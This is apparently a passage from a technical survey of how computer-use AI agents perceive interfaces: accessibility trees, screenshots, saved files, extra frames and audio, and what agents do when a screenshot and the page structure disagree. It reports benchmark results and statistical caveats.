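| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree, the benchmark's own agent software | 51.9% |
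| Screenshots, the benchmark's own agent software | 14.8% |
| Screenshots, Anthropic's computer-use tool | 36.3% |

The two screenshot agents use the same model, but their scores differ by 21.5 points, so the gap must come from their software and available actions. These probably also explain part of the tree's lead. With the tree, the agent has dedicated commands to download and upload files, but with screenshots in the same software, it has to do this by clicking. All 15 tasks that involve ordering medical equipment require handling documents. The agent that had to click solved none of them, while Anthropic's tool solved 11 from screenshots.

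The tree in this test is also unusually good. It covers the whole page, while a screenshot shows only the part in view. Every control has a stable identifier, and Bedi and colleagues note that real hospital and insurance portals rarely offer identifiers this clean. The comparison replaces one channel with another, so it doesn't show what an agent would gain from having both.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test of adding screenshots to the accessibility tree. On a copy of Google Calendar, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 runs (12.5%) with the tree alone and 9 of 105 (8.6%) with both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so adding screenshots could have helped modestly or hurt considerably.

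The comparison is even less informative than the number of runs suggests, because the benchmark has only three calendar tasks, each apparently repeated with about 35 versions of a hostile text planted in the page. That text may have kept success low in both conditions.

### Reading the saved file instead of the screen

The accessibility tree describes what a program displays. A computer also stores the underlying data in files and databases, and in *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works mainly with those. Suppose a spreadsheet cell shows a total of 1,240. The screenshot looks the same whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number, but the file shows which it is.

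StateAct's main agent has a command line, Python and a file editor, but it can't operate the screen. If a step requires looking or clicking, such as dragging a selection, the main agent passes it to a helper agent that works from screenshots. Another helper handles web pages through the DOM. When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result. The checker receives the user's request but not the main agent's account of its work.

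The test used Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Partial credit is the share of each task that the agent got right, averaged across tasks.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent with screenshots | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without the final checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
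| StateAct, main agent operates the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |

StateAct solved about seven more tasks than the standard agent, a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors, and cost about $7.80 per task instead of $72. The screenshot helper accounts for part of StateAct's success, even though the main agent called it in only 28 tasks. The agent with only a command line did worse than the standard agent, but it also lacked the other helpers and the checker.

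Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to what the agent observes. Their strongest evidence is the last row, where giving the main agent control of the screen lowered partial credit by 10.3 points. But that change also removed the screenshot helper, so it altered how the agent divided its work. If the main agent kept its file access, as the description suggests, it had both channels and still did worse than when it left the screen to a helper. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct solved 78.4% and the standard agent solved 77.3%.

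The checker approved 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it. It could detect a missing or unsaved file, and it once found that a calendar contained only 8 of the 14 events the agent had tried to import. But when it read the same source as the main agent, it usually drew the same wrong conclusion. It helped less when the agent misunderstood an instruction, and reasoning errors of that sort were the main cause of 38 of the 79 imperfect results.

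### Motion and sound between screenshots

Most agents take one screenshot per action, every few seconds, and receive no sound. They miss a message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots, and everything said in a video call. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, added an observation layer that fills these gaps without retraining the model:

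1. Software samples the screen about three times a second and keeps up to five frames in which enough pixels have changed.
2. If there is sound, a speech-recognition program transcribes it.
3. The model writes a short note about what is new at each step. The notes stay in its history after the software has removed the images.

The layer also gives the model a text list of the page's elements. On 100 browser tasks that involve motion or sound, the layer raised success from 38% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 37% to 57% for GPT-5.4 and from 21% to 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and Shi then added the layer's parts one at a time for Claude.

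| Observation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38 |
| With the list of page elements | 57 |
| With frames between screenshots | 58 |
| With speech transcripts | 64 |
| With the model's own notes | 82 |

The list of elements, which is unrelated to motion or sound, accounted for almost half of the gain. The extra frames added one successful task when the model wrote no notes and ten when it did.

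The notes seem to account for the next 18 solved tasks, but the gains came in unexpected groups. Li and Shi describe them as notes on visual content, yet the number of solved tasks rose by 19 in the three groups that rely on podcasts, meetings and phone calls, and fell by one across the other groups. With transcripts but no notes, Claude solved only one of the ten podcast tasks. Writing a note may have made the model attend to the transcript, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

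Extra observations can also reduce success. Gemini 3 Flash solved 36 tasks with screenshots, 45 with the complete layer and 57 with everything except the extra frames. Li and Shi found that additional images made the model's actions less accurate, whatever the images showed. On browser games, Claude's successes fell from five in ten to two in ten, probably because processing the extra observations took too long.

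A comparison with a voice model shows that the usefulness of one channel can depend on another. GPT-Realtime-2, which takes in sound directly, solved 2 of 12 spoken tasks when it received screenshots and sound. Its logs show that it heard the names and figures correctly but couldn't find the right form fields. It solved 11 when it also received the list of page elements.

The tasks require information that ordinary screenshots don't capture, so Claude's large gain shows the value of supplying that information. It doesn't show whether the layer would help an agent when a screenshot is blurred, since a phone call transcript, for example, doesn't include the location of the "Submit" button.

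### Looking at the right moment

Extra frames don't prevent an agent from acting on an old one. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, address that with NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen while a larger model does the task. It adds no new channel, but it makes better use of the existing one. The small model has 0.8 billion parameters and answers fixed questions about the current frame, such as whether a dialog has appeared. Simple rules then decide whether to intervene:

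- If a dialog, an error or a new page appears while the agent is thinking, the software stops it and gives it a new screenshot.
- If the target of a planned click has disappeared or moved, the software discards the click.
- After an action, the software waits until the screen has settled, instead of pausing for a fixed time, before it takes the next screenshot.

In a colour-matching game, the agent decided to click on a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent chose correctly from the new screen.

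The next table compares NightWatch with a fixed schedule for the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Each agent attempted every task three times.

| Measure | Fixed schedule | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 100 desktop tasks | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Desktop steps with an action on a stale screen | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Desktop steps with a screenshot taken too early | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Seconds per desktop task outside the model's thinking | 197.4 | 132.7 |
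| Success on 49 tasks with changing web pages | 39.5% | 44.2% |

NightWatch halved the share of stale actions on the desktop, but success barely changed. Most of these desktops stay still unless the agent acts, so a slightly old screenshot is usually good enough, and the agent can often recover when it isn't. The clear benefit was speed, but total time per task fell by only 8% because the larger model's thinking takes up most of that time.

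On changing web pages, the 4.7-point gain is seven more successes in 147 attempts, or about 1.2 standard errors. Su and colleagues also rebuilt the fixed-schedule baseline in their own control software, where it scored 33.3%, so the two versions of the baseline differ by more than NightWatch's lead over the better one. With the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B, success was 34.7% with or without NightWatch.

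The 49 web tasks come from Li and Shi's benchmark and need no sound. Su and colleagues tested MiMo on them using Li and Shi's observation layer without its list of page elements. MiMo solved 37.4%, compared with 39.5% when it used plain screenshots. This fits the breakdown for Claude, in which the frames alone added almost nothing.

### What happens when one channel gets worse

LiveCraft, HealthAdminBench and the calendar test didn't damage any channel, so their results only cover success with undamaged observations. RealGUINoise did disturb the interface, but its least and most affected web agents differed in far more than the number of channels.

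The 2024 OSWorld study comes closest to providing the four measurements needed. Shrinking GPT-4V's screenshots hurt its performance less when the agent also had numbered boxes and the names of elements in text, which is consistent with the text protecting it. But the boxes also meant the agent did not have to give coordinates, which could also explain the difference, and the samples were very small.

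Lim and colleagues provide three of the four measurements, from simulated apartments. A correct inventory of every room seemed to help under clean conditions. With the inventory, success fell by ten points when the agent's list of visible objects omitted 40% of them. The drop without the inventory is unknown, so these results don't show whether the inventory made the missing objects less harmful.

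Liu and colleagues' tool for Mac tasks, which combines channels, helped more in apps with good accessibility data than in apps with missing accessibility data. If combining channels protected an agent, the tool should have helped more where the data was missing, but the gain there came from too few successes to settle the question.

In an experiment that more closely resembles degradation, Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as StateAct's screenshot helper with SFR-CUA, a smaller model that is worse at operating a screen. The table gives average partial credit, in per cent, and includes each model working alone from screenshots.

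| Test | Opus 4.8 on the screen | SFR-CUA on the screen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, screen only | 80.9 | 66.9 | 14.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified, StateAct | 81.9 | 81.1 | 0.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0, screen only | 54.8 | 7.6 | 47.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, StateAct | 61.6 | 43.2 | 18.4 |

Access to files appears to make up for nearly all of the loss on the shorter tasks and more than half on the longer ones. This comparison overstates how much file access protects the agent, because SFR-CUA had to plan the whole task when it worked alone, whereas Opus did the planning in both versions of StateAct. The screenshots were also intact, and a blurred one would affect even a strong helper. The main agent might not detect that the helper's report was unreliable.

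On the longer tasks, StateAct with the weaker helper received 43.2% partial credit, slightly below the 45.9% of the agent that had only a command line. A poor second channel can add little or nothing if the agent relies on it for steps that it can't check in the files.

A second channel doesn't help much against a fault that affects both channels, and delay often affects both. In LiveCraft, a text description of a zombie's position goes out of date as fast as a screenshot of it. Switching from a paused game to one that kept running cut Opus's score from 81.0 to 51.2 with text and tool commands, and from 38.4 to 30.3 with screenshots, keyboard and mouse. The running game also brings attacks that make the task harder, so outdated observations explain only part of either drop.

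## Which source agents believe when screenshot and page structure disagree

An agent that receives both a screenshot and the page structure (the HTML, DOM or accessibility tree) normally gets many of the same facts from each, and it has to follow one when they disagree. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which source seven models followed. All seven often repeated incorrect text from the structure, even when they could read the correct text in the screenshot.

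### How the two sources come apart

Page structure can contradict the screen without any tampering:

- **Contradictory labels:** A developer changes a button from "Buy" to "Reserve" but leaves the old `aria-label` in the HTML.
- **Undrawn elements:** The structure still lists the items of a menu that has closed.
- **Stale snapshots:** The software copies the DOM, a share price changes from 41.20 to 41.35, and then the software takes the screenshot.

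*Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022) reports a check of 59,555 Android screens from the Rico collection, in which human annotators found at least one invalid element on 37.4% of the screens and about one invalid element for every eight valid ones. "Invalid" covers elements missing from the screenshot, but also misaligned outlines and greyed-out elements behind a dialog. When Zhang and colleagues had two people review 250 of the flagged elements, both agreed that the element was absent in only 114 cases. Missing elements are therefore probably much rarer than the 37.4% suggests, at least after Li and colleagues' filtering, which had already removed elements the app marked as invisible.

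### One control with two texts

One of Zhang and colleagues' test questions uses a screenshot of a real website in which a highlighted control reads "Reservations". They changed the matching DOM entry to "Budget Truck", left the screenshot alone, and asked the model to choose the control's text from a fixed set of answers.

| What the model receives | Text in the screenshot | Text in the DOM | What the answer reveals |
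|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | Reservations | – | Whether the model can read the control |
| Structure only | – | Budget Truck | Whether it can find the DOM entry |
| Both, in agreement | Reservations | Reservations | Whether it can answer with both sources |
| Both, in conflict | Reservations | Budget Truck | Which source it follows |

If the model answers "Reservations" in the third condition and "Budget Truck" in the fourth, the DOM entry must have changed its answer, because nothing else differs. The study's main measure, the perception-fusion gap, is how often the model switches to the structure's value when the sources conflict, among probes it gets right from the screenshot alone.

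A model might guess "Reservations" from the rest of the page without reading the control. As a check, four open models also read a tight crop of the control, and were correct 91% to 93% of the time. Counting only the probes where the model read the crop correctly left the gap about the same or slightly larger.

The full set has 735 probes. Fixed rules produced 230 conflicts, with 120 in website text, 50 in phone controls such as icons and switches, and 60 in desktop toolbar items. A crawler found 225 natural conflicts on 38 live websites: 55 contradictory `aria-label` texts, 105 contradictory `title` texts (which browsers show as tooltips) and 65 stale snapshots. The rest are the 250 Android elements and 30 control questions about visible ones.

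The results include only the 182 natural web probes for which two annotators confirmed the value on the screen. These annotators were apparently AI models, whereas people checked the Android elements.

### How often models followed the structure

The table gives percentages. The first two columns cover the edited website texts, and the last two cover natural conflicts that annotators had confirmed. For the natural conflicts, the study reports results only from the four open models.

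| Model | Right from screenshot alone | Followed edited text | Followed stale snapshot | Reported absent element as visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 55 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 72 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90 | 61 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 41 | 38 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85 | 77 | 76 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 79 | 88 | 94 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92 | 51 | 45 | 75 |

The perception-fusion gap on edited text ranged from 30% for Qwen2.5-VL to 75% for InternVL3. For comparison, GPT-5.4 gave the value from the page structure 94% of the time when it received no screenshot.

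The stale snapshots show that the effect doesn't depend on artificial edits. The four open models read 94% to 96% of the natural web probes correctly from the screenshot alone. The exact rates are uncertain because the 42 scored snapshots come from only 11 websites, and several tickers on one site may produce the same mistake.

Contradictory labels misled the models at most 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that such labels usually describe an element rather than repeat its text. Another, simpler reason may be that a page's HTML normally contains the visible text next to the label, so a model that received both could also have found the right answer in the structure.

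The results for absent elements partly reflect poor vision. From the screenshot alone, Qwen2.5-VL noticed only 45% of the absences. Among the absences each model noticed, the page structure changed the answer to "visible" in 98% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, 93% for InternVL3, 63% for OS-Atlas and 2% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL was rarely misled by undrawn elements but was among the models most often misled by wrong text. Zhang and colleagues infer that greater scale alone won't fix the problem, though Qwen3-VL also belongs to a newer generation than Qwen2.5-VL.

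Models relied less on the structure for non-text elements. When the structure listed a phone icon or switch as a text label, five of the seven models still followed the screenshot 80% to 98% of the time. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, at 42%, and OS-Atlas, at 40%. OS-Atlas was trained to act on lists of interface elements, which may have made it rely on them more.

### Telling the model which source counts

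GPT-5.4's answers on the edited website texts changed greatly with the prompt.

| Prompt | Followed the structure |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 55% |
| Neutral, with a shortened DOM | 58% |
| Screenshot placed before the structure | 24% |
| Warning that the structure may be stale | 8% |
| Statement that the screenshot is authoritative | 10% |
| False value deleted from the structure | 14% |

GPT-5.4 could evidently use the screenshot when the prompt indicated which source to prefer. With a neutral prompt, a model can't determine which of two conflicting values is newer.

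Instructions may also explain some of the difference between models and people. Two annotators who received both sources followed the structure on only 3% of 120 edited conflicts, and on 5% of those involving website text. But they were told to pick the value on the screen, whereas the models' prompt was neutral. When told that the screenshot was authoritative, GPT-5.4 got fairly close to the human rate.

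To find out where the wrong answers came from, the researchers blanked the part of Qwen2.5-VL's input that held the false text in the page structure. The model then gave the screenshot's value in 63% of the cases where it had followed the structure, compared with 3% when they blanked the same amount of randomly chosen structure. The model had evidently copied the false text, though the test doesn't explain why it preferred that text to the image.

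### From a wrong answer to a wrong click

The wrong beliefs also affected actions. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models in AndroidWorld, which runs real apps on an emulated phone, and MiniWoB++, a set of short web exercises. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their texts and positions, and had to choose the number of the element to click for a given label. With a correct list, at most 5% of clicks were wrong. When the researchers swapped the target's text with another element's, 91% to 100% were wrong. They carried out some of these clicks on the emulated phone, and 25 of the 36 they could verify opened the wrong page.

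Much of this is due to how the agent selects a target. To follow the screenshot, the agent has to find the "Submit" button in the image, estimate its position, and choose the list entry at that position, even though the entry's text is now "Cancel". The next table gives Qwen2.5-VL's results on the phone screens, in per cent.

| How the agent names its target | Wrong clicks, correct list | Wrong clicks, swapped texts | Clicks that followed the structure, swapped texts |
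|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43 | 50 | 11 |
| Element identifier | 12 | 84 | 64 |
| Number in the list | 4 | 95 | 90 |
| Text label | 2 | 100 | 98 |

Giving coordinates kept Qwen2.5-VL from being misled by the false element list, but its clicks were inaccurate. UGround and Aguvis, which were trained to give coordinates, did better, with wrong click rates of only 5% and 11% on the web exercises with swapped texts. Giving coordinates didn't help when the researchers added an element to the list that wasn't drawn on the screen and asked the agent to click it. Qwen2.5-VL still acted on that element 84% of the time.

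A test with GPT-5.4 links beliefs to clicks more directly. The test presented 120 conflicts, first as questions and then as clicking tasks with swapped lists. The model clicked the wrong element in 65% of the cases where its answer had followed the page structure and in 26% of those where it had followed the screenshot. In the remaining cases, it reported that it couldn't find the target. The difference between the two rates is too large to be due to chance, but some pages may be harder to read, which would cause both kinds of error.

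Zhang and colleagues also ran 62 web exercises of up to six clicks, giving agents a false list only at the first step. Success rates fell from 77–86% to 21–29%, depending on the model. When the first click followed the false list, agents recovered in 41–63% of the exercises that normally take one click, but in at most 3% of the longer ones.

That 3% may be due more to the exercises than to how agents behave in general. In 30 of the 62, the agent has to click buttons in a given order, so a wrong first click may make success impossible, whereas on an ordinary website an agent can often go back.

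### Checking the target before clicking

The researchers compared three remedies on four open models. The table shows the range across models on the web exercises with swapped texts. Refusing to act counts as a failure.

| Remedy | Failed actions | Clicks on the element that the structure named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 93–98% |
| Prompt to prefer the screenshot | 95–100% | 92–97% |
| Check a crop of the target and refuse if it doesn't match | 96–100% | 22–38% |
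| Check a crop, then search the screen for a match | 56–75% | 28–43% |

A prompt that worked well for GPT-5.4's answers barely improved these clicks. The two tests used different models, so they don't show that the same model would answer correctly and then click wrongly. Still, a list with false texts makes it hard for an agent to act on a correct belief.

Refusing prevents many wrong clicks but doesn't increase the number of tasks completed. Searching for a match increases that number but takes about two extra model calls per action. On the denser phone screens, it took three to six extra calls, and 68% to 94% of actions still failed.

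### When following the structure is the better policy

Agents have good reasons to rely on page structure. Liu and colleagues note that a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a control is enabled or has keyboard focus. Takeshita and colleagues found that agents succeeded much more often with the accessibility tree than with screenshots alone, although the tree didn't separate a dialog from the unreachable controls behind it.

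Suppose the structure is wrong for a share *p*ₛ of questions, and the model misreads the screenshot for a share *p*ᵢ. An agent that always follows one source inherits its error rate, so following the structure is better when *p*ₛ is below *p*ᵢ, provided both kinds of mistake cost the same. If there are only two possible answers and the errors are independent, the chance that the structure is right when the sources disagree is:

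*P*(structure right | conflict) = (1 − *p*ₛ)*p*ᵢ / [(1 − *p*ₛ)*p*ᵢ + *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

| Structure wrong | Structure right in a conflict, model misreads 5% of screenshots | Structure right in a conflict, model misreads 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 93% |
| 20% | 17% | 73% |

The open models misread 4% to 6% of the natural web probes, so following the page structure instead of the screenshot is better only if the structure is wrong less than about 5% of the time. The structure may well be that reliable for a menu label, but it may not be for a share price copied a few seconds before the screenshot. An agent that uses one rule for both will do badly on one of them.

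Zhang and colleagues' conflict probes can't show which source is better to trust overall, because the structure is always wrong in them. A model that ignored the structure would get a perfect score if it could read every screenshot. The researchers therefore also ran 180 probes with correct structure and a blurred target. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 got only 54% and 59% right from the blurred image alone, close to guessing, but 95% and 100% right when they also had the structure. A correct second source can thus protect a model's answers against blur, but when the structure was false and the target blurred, the two models repeated the false value 84% and 92% of the time.

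A model that follows text doesn't necessarily have a fixed preference for it, and earlier results were mixed. *Words or Vision* (2025) reported a "blind faith in text" across ten models, while *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that many models favoured the image even when asked to report the text.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that fits both. They gave four small open models 2,765 pairs of images and passages that supported different answers, and damaged each source by varying amounts. A simple sum predicted the models' preferences well:

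*s* = *β*ₜ*e*ₜ + *β*ᵥ*e*ᵥ + *π*₀

Here *s* is positive when the model prefers the passage's answer. The terms *e*ₜ and *e*ᵥ measure how strongly the passage and the image each move the model towards that answer on their own, *β*ₜ and *β*ᵥ are their weights, and *π*₀ is the model's preference without either source. For Qwen3.5-4B on real-world photographs, the evidence from undamaged passages was 2.88 times as strong as the evidence from images. The model weighted text only about two thirds as heavily as images, but the passages still had almost twice the influence.

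A page's structure likewise states a value outright, while the model must read it from the image in a screenshot. But Barua and colleagues measure how strongly a source sways the model, not how often the source is right. An old share price in the page's structure is as clear as a current one, so a model that weighs evidence this way has no basis for discounting the old one.

When a value changes, rereading it can be better than trusting either source. In a test from *One Step, Four Clocks*, a login code changed while Qwen3.8-27B was deciding what to type. The model failed all 100 attempts with the original code and succeeded in all 100 when software substituted the newest code just before typing. Restarting the model from a new screenshot worked 98 times. When the target was a balloon moving at 4 pixels per second, restarting always failed because the new decision also took too long, but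 updating only the click position always worked. These updates used rules written for each task, so a general agent would first have to recognise which value had changed.

### Conflicts in everyday tasks

We don't yet know how often agents encounter these conflicts. Zhang and colleagues' crawler found 225 natural conflicts, but they don't report how many elements it examined, so we can't calculate a rate. Su and colleagues provide a rough comparison from web tasks designed to change. When they switched off the check that discards outdated clicks, the target had changed before 15.9% of the actions aimed at a particular element. But those changes happened while the agent was thinking, which usually takes much longer than the gap between copying the DOM and taking a screenshot.

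The effect on complete tasks is also unknown. The multi-step tests used short exercises and deliberately swapped labels, and no agent met a natural conflict in the middle of a long task. A stale price could ruin a purchase, but it wouldn't harm an agent that only needs to find the "Log out" button. The results on confirmed natural conflicts come only from open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the strongest current agents would make the same mistake.
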